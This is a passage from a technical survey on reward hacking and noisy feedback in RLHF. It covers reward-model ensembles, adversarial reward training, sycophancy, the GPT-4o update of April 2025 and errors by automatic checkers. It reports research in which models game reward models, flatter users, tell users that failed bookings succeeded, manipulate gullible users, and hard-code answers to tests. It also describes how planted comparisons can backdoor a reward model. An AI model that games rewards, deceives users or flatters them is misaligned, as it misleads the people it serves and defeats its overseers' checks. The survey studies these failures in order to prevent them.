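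The ensembles' results followed the same order. Each method chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with a summary from the starting policy. It rated the chosen summary higher 90% of the time for an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining, 87.3% for one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single model. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well as the more cautious rules or better. With different pretraining, the worst-case rule reached only 88.3%.

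In reinforcement learning, ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization. With the smallest reward models, reducing the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 when the policy was trained against a single model. When the policy was trained against the average score of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. These scores may understate the damage, because the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. According to ratings from PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons, further training made responses worse in more cases.

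The clearest failures were changes in style. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member had the same effect for three of the five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contain an error but also less useful.

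Averaging could not prevent these changes, because all the members gave high scores to the same features. Correcting labels might not have prevented the shift to lists either, since the labels showed no preference for them. The reward models apparently learned something from ordinary responses that led them to favour lists once the policy started writing a different kind of text. Ensemble members often disagree about close comparisons, where a small difference between models changes which response scores higher. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the variance penalty then has no effect.

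### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. Their results differ on how much overoptimization remains, probably mainly because their labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues' noise reversed labels without favouring any particular style, so it was unlikely to give their five models a shared bias toward long answers or lists. Human labels can favour particular styles, and models trained on them can exaggerate a slight preference. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, for example, raters preferred summaries that were only slightly longer, but the trained policy doubled their length.

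Errors in the gold model also go undetected when its score is the only measure. If it scores lists too highly, a policy that writes more lists gets a higher gold score, which looks like an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could recognise the shift to lists as a failure because they read the responses and compared them with the training data.

The training procedures also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a single run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for a fixed, long period at each setting of the KL penalty. A policy that trains longer has more time to find weaknesses in the proxy. The result that conservative ensembles prevent overoptimization therefore holds for limited training with proxies whose errors are mostly independent.

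### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put these findings into mathematical form. Suppose J reward models use the same scale, and each model's error, its score minus the true quality, has variance σ². If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

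J independent models would reduce the variance to σ²/J. The correlated ensemble is therefore worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which the paper traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook, to adjust for interviewing people who resemble each other.

For five models with a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the effective size is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here. These five models cut the typical error to 82% of a single model's, whereas five independent models would cut it to 45%.

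Optimizing the policy for high scores amplifies the ensemble's remaining error. If the policy picks the highest-scoring of K responses and the errors follow a bell curve or have thinner tails, the score overstates quality by at most about √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. For 64 responses, this limit is 2.9σ for a single model, 2.4σ for the five correlated models, and 1.3σ for five independent ones.

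Under the same model, disagreement between the reward models can reveal little of their error. With five reward models and an error correlation of 0.6, 68% of each one's error variance remains in the average, where the policy can exploit it, and the other 32% appears as disagreement. If the correlation rises to 0.9, 92% remains and only 8% appears as disagreement, so the ensemble looks more certain even though its average has larger errors.

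For a single response, a developer cannot detect an error shared by all the models from their scores alone. Suppose all five models give a response a score of 3. Its true quality may be 3, or it may be 0, with every model overrating it by 3 points. No formula that uses only the scores can tell these cases apart, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as a fresh human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

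The 50 planted comparisons in version (d) of the example dataset could create this problem. If five reward models train on the full dataset, each can learn the same backdoor, and they will agree about responses to prompts with the attacker's cue. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data avoids this.

Real judges appear to share many errors. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models. That may be too low, because they had to use another model's scores as the truth, and any random error in those scores looks like an error that all four models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an effective size of 2.2 for nine language models acting as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand. In about half of the verdicts on the items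 that all nine got wrong, the judges wrongly reported a contradiction, so they also tended to make the same kind of error.

Using models from different developers does not solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems by training on the average verdict of four evaluators. Three were fixed models from different families, and the fourth was the model being trained. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), also reports that judges from different model families can miss the same error.

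If the reward models in an ensemble share most of their errors, the rule for combining them makes little difference. Afrin and Shihab tested six rules on mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. About 37% of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 10% of problems. The other rules, which included the worst case, a variance penalty and weights based on correlated errors, did so for 7.5% to 10.8%, and none of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The ensemble of five did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points on average, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

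Averaging reward models still has a theoretical justification when their errors are not shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's responses, the gains from training against it carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to calculate how quickly averaging more models helps. But adding models does not remove an error that all of them share.

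### Merging the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. It fine-tunes the reward models from the same pretrained model and trains the policy with the single averaged model.

If a score were a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights would give exactly the average score. But averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless network. *WARM* explains that averaging works for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretraining because they remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that all the models on a straight line between their parameters also perform well.

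In a summarisation test, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues also report that averaging makes the reward more reliable on unfamiliar text and less sensitive to inconsistent preferences. However, the averaged models must share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models make more of the same errors. Averaging parameters saves computation, but it rules out combining separately pretrained models, which form a more effective ensemble.

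*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety inside one model. Fu and Xue copy certain layers of a language model to make eight "experts", one of which is always active while the other seven specialise in different inputs. After training the model on comparisons, they merge the experts into a reward model of the original size. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that used four or six specialised experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than both parameter averaging and ensembles of four reward models under any of Coste and colleagues' three rules.

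The gold score still fell after its peak, so some overoptimization remained. The reward models were also weak. The ordinary one agreed with human labels on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, and the best merged one on 57.6%. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it could share their errors.

### Training reward models on responses that fool them

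A developer can also search for a reward model's weaknesses before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version of this Adv-RM. It works as follows:

1. Train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses, but that a second reward model scores very low.
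2. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model.
5. Attack the new model and repeat.

The attacks worked on large, highly ranked reward models. Human judges found that they succeeded on all the tested prompts against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and 79% against its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

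After two rounds of training, the same kind of attack no longer worked on the smaller reward models that Bukharin and colleagues trained for their policy experiments. Policies trained against these models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. Their peak quality in the synthetic experiments was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that developers had less need to stop training at exactly the right moment. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

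Adv-RM relies on disagreement only where it is informative. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold scores (−0.05), but on the attacking policy's responses the correlation was −0.70. A variance penalty applied throughout training would therefore mostly add noise while the policy still writes ordinary text, which may partly explain why the plain mean did so well in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. When an attack fails, the added pair may have the wrong label, because nobody checks that the attacking response is worse. If both reward models overrate the same response, the attacker earns no reward for finding it.

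Later work supports the general approach. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the starting policy than those trained against ordinary reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training brought no statistically significant further improvement. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead build the reward from a few non-negative factors, with an estimate of uncertainty, to deal with both noisy labels and misleading features in one model. They also report less overoptimization.

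A developer who knows a reward model's weakness may be able to remove it without retraining. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits only the model's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of internal features. The method collects pairs in which the model prefers a flawed response to a good one, calculates the average difference between their features, and removes the part of the weights that points in the direction of that difference. Across eight reward models, this raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response by 21.1 percentage points for the targeted flaws, and it had little effect on most others.

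Their benchmark also shows which errors an ensemble might cancel. On one type of response with fake authority, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model preferred the good response 94% of the time and a small Skywork model only 34%, so combining different models could help. When the flawed response left out necessary caveats, none of the eight models was right more than 77% of the time, and one was right only 21%. Editing can reduce such an error even if every model makes it, but the developer first needs examples of the flaw. Training can lead a policy to flaws for which nobody has collected examples.

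## Errors that most of the feedback shares

An ensemble cannot cancel an error that all its members learned from the same data. Cleaning often does no better, because many cleaning methods treat the majority's opinion as correct. When the majority is wrong, these methods keep the errors and remove feedback from the people who were right.

### How agreement checks strengthen a shared error

In version (c) of the example dataset, 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and all 2,000 favour the longer answer. Suppose these errors come from 2,500 close comparisons in which the shorter answer is slightly better, but each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the longer one. Every rater judges the other 7,500 comparisons correctly. With one label each, the close comparisons get 2,000 wrong labels and 500 right ones.

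If the developer collects three labels per comparison and takes the majority, the chance of a wrong result on a close comparison is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

so the number of wrong labels rises from 2,000 to 2,240. With five raters it rises to 2,355. When errors fall at random on 20% of labels, three raters cut the error rate in half, but here every extra pair of raters makes the result worse.

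The developer could instead keep only the comparisons on which all three raters agree. That leaves 1,280 wrong labels and 20 right ones from the 2,500 close comparisons. The noise rate of the whole dataset falls from 20% to 14.5%, but the ratio of wrong to right labels among the close comparisons rises from 4:1 to 64:1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer's reward advantage in those comparisons grows from log 4 (1.4) to log 64 (4.2). A policy trained against this reward can gain three times as much by padding its answers.

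The raters in this example lean the same way without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about working conditions. If long, distressing shifts push raters' preferences in one direction, neither averaging nor quality control based on agreement removes the bias, even when each person judges independently. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data.

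Robust losses have the same weakness. Suppose the model already gives the longer answer a lead of 3 on the close comparisons. Under the logistic loss, the 500 correct labels lower the lead with a combined force of about 476, and the 2,000 wrong ones raise it with a force of only 95, so the lead shrinks towards 1.4. The sigmoid loss gives little weight to labels that contradict the model, so the forces become 23 and 90, and the lead keeps growing. rDPO does no better, even with ε set to the true average error rate of 20%. It assumes that a fifth of the labels in any group are wrong, and because a fifth of these labels favour the shorter answer, it treats all of those as errors.

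### Sycophancy in preference data

Length is easy to measure, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is harder to detect because agreeing is often the right response.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence that raters reward sycophancy. It described pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and used a regression to see which ones predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful answers, so agreement was not the only thing they rewarded.

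*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates justified from unjustified agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid and then grade how strongly each response endorsed it. The model's judgment of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers in 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers applied this method to three datasets: Anthropic-HH, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

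| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is appropriate. That fits two of the datasets better than the third, Chatbot Arena. The largest gap they list there is for invalid moral claims, where a good response would disagree. This may be because the voters in Chatbot Arena were real users judging answers to their own questions.

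A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer responses that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong.

A weak preference can also have a large effect once a policy trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same formula for the best policy as DPO, with its factor of e^(r/β). Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model endorses it 20% of the time. Raters prefer the endorsement 60 to 40, so its reward is 0.4 higher. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsing by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 0.25 to nearly 14, so the model now endorses the belief 93% of the time.

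Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimization increases sycophancy whenever agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the average favours correction. The effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, because training has little to amplify.

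The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief in the prompt. The penalty is just large enough to keep the trained policy from being more sycophantic than the starting model, and in the example it would be 0.4. To apply it, a developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, and the comparisons don't record either.

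Replacing the raters with a language model does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote two versions of a judge model's grading instructions, one emphasising values such as supportiveness and empathy and the other playing them down, and trained a small Llama model on each version's grades. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the values emphasised. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and values chosen at random moved the result in either direction.

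### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the account doesn't measure the effect of each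 change separately.

Given enough weight, a useful signal can push the policy toward flattery even when nobody mislabels anything. Suppose the main reward scores a correcting answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correcting answer wins by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If they make up half, it loses by 0.25.

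OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But that test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model trained to win users' approval could be expected to pass. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

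After the withdrawal, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and A/B tests look good. Other changes were an optional early testing phase for users and more weight on hands-on testing.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it will help less when they never find out that the advice was bad. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

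### Training on simulated users

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains directly on users' approval. The experiments used Llama 3 8B and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In some conversations, users asked for support with a harmful habit, advice on a risky decision, or an opinion on politics. In others, they asked the model to book a ticket and did not know that the booking tool had failed.

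When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged harmful habits, endorsed extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a more realistic version of the conversations about harmful habits, only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else proper advice. The result resembles the backdoor in version (d), but the cue is the user's personality and no attacker planted the behaviour.

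Williams and colleagues then tried cleaning the feedback by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and veto the harmful ones. They tested four versions: a simple instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem in every setting.

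For harmful habits and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. For bookings, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often did not flag this as harmful, and a user would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

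Mixing in ordinary safety data did not work well either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which makes a harmful model look safer. Those tests had barely detected the problem even without the safety data, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the starting model. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would give such feedback.

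### Random mistakes by automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code on tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program may still fail a correct answer because of its format, or pass incorrect code because the tests are incomplete.

Models can tolerate many of these mistakes if they are random. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With correct rewards, its accuracy on a standard test rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.0%. At 50%, where the reward contains no information, training collapsed.

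As with random label errors, the advantage of being right shrinks, here from 1 to 0.2, but stays positive. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, develops this into a theory in which the outcome depends on the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Noise only slows learning if this difference is positive, but training makes the model worse if it is negative.

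A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. If the checker passes a share f of wrong answers and fails a share g of right ones, the corrected reward is

(r − f) / (1 − f − g)

where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a pass is worth 1.29 and a fail −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

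Correcting rewards with a fixed shift and rescaling has no effect in GRPO, a widely used algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels both changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* adapts the correction to such algorithms by estimating how often rewards are reversed and then removing the resulting bias from the learning signal. Like rDPO, it treats errors as random reversals.

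### Is the tolerance real?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute claims that models learn well from bad rewards, including an earlier finding that a model improved almost as much with an answer key thought to be entirely wrong as with a correct one. They rechecked that key and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed those, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8 to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

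Zhu and Kang tested five improved training algorithms, including a noise correction given the true error rates, on an answer key in which half of the answers were wrong. All five remained 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary training on a correct key. To study errors made by people, they took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of the answers. Training on the corrected answers raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1% across several large models, and the noise correction did not consistently recover the accuracy lost to the wrong answers.

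These results are closer to Lv and colleagues' than they first appear. Reversing 40% of rewards lowered their model's accuracy by nearly 4 points, which looks small beside its gain of 67, but most of that gain did not require correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning, accuracy briefly reached 70%. The model apparently already knew much of the mathematics and needed training mainly to use it. Accurate rewards matter for the last few points, which may be the ones a developer most wants.

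A reversed reward is wrong at random, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, so the model found them easily and earned more than twice the average reward it earned with a correct key.

Tolerance also varies between models. Lv and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B coped much worse than Qwen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly reports that when the answer keys were wrong, Qwen models still improved on new problems, while Llama models tended to fit the wrong answers. More computation may not make up for a noisy checker. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small Qwen models trained with a noisy checker still did worse than those trained with an accurate one, even when they wrote many more answers per question.

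### Consistent mistakes by automatic checkers

A checker that makes the same mistake every time affects training very differently. Suppose a checker passes any answer that contains a certain word. At the start, 20% of answers are right and 4% contain the word, so the checker wrongly passes only 4% of wrong answers, a tenth of the rate in Lv and colleagues' test. But answers with the word always earn the reward, while the others earn it about 20% of the time, so training makes the word more common until nearly every answer contains it. Once every answer passes, the rewards no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, and learning stops.

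Consistent false failures tend to disappear during training. If the checker fails right answers in a certain format, the policy stops using that format.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on long sums with decimals. Random errors and consistent false failures only delayed learning. Even a checker that failed every answer written in English only delayed it, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Consistent false passes made some models stop improving early and others lose nearly all their ability.

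The outcome depended on what came with the rewarded feature. When the checker passed answers containing a polite opening word, the model added the word but otherwise reasoned much as before, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the rewarded word was associated with programming, the model began writing code and making up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues measure this by comparing the average true quality of answers that contain a feature with that of other answers to the same question. Common features that went with bad answers caused accuracy to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared.

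The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and the learner's accuracy levelled off. Halving this range to cover only answers on one side of the right one reduced the checker's initial mistakes but made training go worse. The narrower range rewarded errors that were consistently in one direction. A developer who measures a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers could therefore choose the more harmful of two checkers.

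### Cheating learned from correct labels

A model can even learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 blog post, describes an experiment with programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing code that treated it as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

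1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions, using a language-model judge and then manual checks.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on the honest solutions.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model cheated more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, it cheated less.

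The likely explanation is the reasoning before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, although the final code was honest. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked, and sometimes acted on it. The labels were correct but covered only the final code, so the filter did not remove the reasoning.

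The effect also depended on the model. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, because they already cheated often. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this kind of task and with a small dataset. They do not think it explains cheating by today's leading models.

The same mechanism can also help the developer. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) leave flawed examples in the data and add an instruction that asks for the flaw. For instance, if some solutions work only on the given tests, the training prompts ask for code that works only on the given tests. Training can then tie the behaviour to the instruction, and the model is less likely to behave that way without it. Instructions that brought out the flaw more strongly before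 training also did more to reduce it afterwards.

This method makes the learner robust without corrected labels, but the developer has to know about the flaw to ask for it. The behaviour may also remain in the model. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on such code with an instruction that described the model as a malicious assistant. The resulting models still gave harmful answers under several other instructions, including a harmless one. A test without those instructions could miss the problem.

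### Checks from outside the feedback

None of these errors shows up as disagreement within the feedback, so a developer needs evidence without the same bias. For version (c), a small sample is enough. If experts with time to check the content review 200 random comparisons, they should find about 40 wrong labels. About 20 of those would favour the longer answer if the errors were random, but in version (c) all 40 do. The review therefore indicates both the error rate and its cause, which more labels from the same raters could not do. But the experts must judge differently from the raters. A second group with the same instructions and the same few minutes per comparison may also choose the longer answer.

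For sycophancy, the outside evidence is whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader determines this before evaluating the response, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased. OpenAI's expert testers also provided evidence from outside the ratings, but the company had no rule for what to do when the testers and users disagreed.

A developer who uses an automatic checker can occasionally substitute a slower, more accurate one. Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When false passes had only made progress level off, using the perfect checker in one step out of ten restored most of the lost accuracy. When false passes had caused collapse, one step in ten only slowed it, and the perfect checker was needed in every second step to prevent it. In most runs, the model learned to solve the problems but also kept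 producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker. The faulty checker then passed every answer, so nearly all further learning came from the steps with the perfect one.

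## Combining cleaning with a robust learner

Cleaning rarely catches every wrong label, so a developer may want to clean the data and then train on the rest with a robust loss. The two steps can interfere with each other, because a loss that corrects for wrong labels relies on an estimate of how common they are, and cleaning changes how common they are.

### An outdated noise rate

In version (a) of the example dataset, 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong at random. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. The filter deletes 1,600 wrong labels and 400 correct ones. The remaining 8,000 comparisons include 400 wrong labels, a noise rate of 5%.

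By the bound for rDPO, a noisy dataset is worth about (1 − 2ε)² times as many clean comparisons, which is the same as

(correct labels − wrong labels)² / total

This gives 3,600 before filtering and 6,480 after, so the filter nearly doubles the value of the data even though it discards a fifth of it.

Now suppose the developer trains on the filtered data with rDPO but leaves ε at 0.2. If m is the margin a comparison would have with its correct label, the average loss is

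0.95 × [0.8L(m) − 0.2L(−m)] / 0.6 + 0.05 × [0.8L(−m) − 0.2L(m)] / 0.6
= 1.25L(m) − 0.25L(−m)

With ε set to 0.05, the average would be L(m), the loss on clean data. The extra terms leave the average loss with no lower bound. At large margins L(m) is close to zero and L(−m) is close to m, so the average loss is −0.70 at a margin of 3 and −2.5 at a margin of 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. The extra terms also add 0.25 to the upward push on every margin, however large it already is. In DPO, a growing margin means the policy is moving further from the starting model.

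Combining the filter with the corrected loss can do harm even when each helps on its own. Plain DPO would be safer here. With 5% noise, its optimal margin between the preferred and rejected responses is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, enough to rank them correctly with high confidence.

Setting ε too low is much less dangerous. If the developer assumes 2% when the true rate is 5%, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, slightly above the margin for plain DPO. By contrast, the loss has no lower bound whenever the assumed rate exceeds the true one. A short training run also limits the damage from an outdated setting, because at a margin of zero that setting only raises the force from 0.5 to 0.75. That may be one reason cleaning still helped rDPO in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

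### Measuring the noise that remains

The remedy is to estimate the noise rate again after cleaning. The filter cannot provide this estimate because it has already removed every label it would flag as wrong, but experts can check a random sample of the remaining comparisons. In a sample of 200, they should find about 10 wrong labels, which gives an estimate of 5% with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Since overestimates do more harm, a cautious developer would set ε near the bottom of that range.

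The experts' own mistakes inflate the estimate. If they are wrong on 5% of comparisons, independently of the raters, they will disagree with 9.5% of the labels. A developer who treats every disagreement as a rater's error would then assume almost twice the true rate. If d is the rate of disagreement and q is the experts' error rate, the corrected estimate is

(d − q) / (1 − 2q)

which gives 0.045/0.9, or 5%.

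A single noise rate, even if it is the correct average, can fit the data even worse after cleaning than before, because filters miss errors on hard comparisons more often than on easy ones. In the earlier example of uneven noise, 10% of labels were wrong on the easy half of the comparisons and 30% on the hard half. Suppose the filter catches all 500 errors on the easy comparisons and 1,100 of the 1,500 on the hard ones, and the 400 correct labels it deletes are all on hard ones. The overall noise rate is again 5%, but it is zero on the easy comparisons and 11% on the hard ones.

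### Learning error rates from a clean subset

The checked sample can also show which mistakes people make. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a clean subset, a small set of examples with trustworthy labels, to correct the loss on all the others:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its predictions. This estimates how often people give each label to examples of that class.
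3. Train a new classifier, using forward correction with these error rates on the untrusted examples.
4. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

They tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photos at eleven levels of corruption, from no wrong labels to complete corruption, and averaged the error rates. With 5% of the images trusted, the results depended on the kind of mistake:

| Method | Random labels | Each class confused with one other |
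|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| All images, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Forward correction, no trusted labels | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Trusted-data correction | 9.0% | 6.6% |

Trusted labels added almost nothing when the errors were random, because forward correction could estimate the error rates from the noisy labels. They helped a lot when the errors were consistent. If people call every cat a dog, the noisy labels still separate cats from other animals, and a few trusted cats are enough to reveal the swap. Raising the trusted share from 5% to 25% reduced the error only from 6.6% to 6.1%.

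The method can fail to help when the clean subset is very small. On photos of house numbers with random label errors, it had 28.1% error with 1% of labels trusted, compared with 25.5% for no correction. It also assumes that every example of a class has the same chance of each labeling mistake, although training directly on the trusted examples relaxes this assumption slightly.

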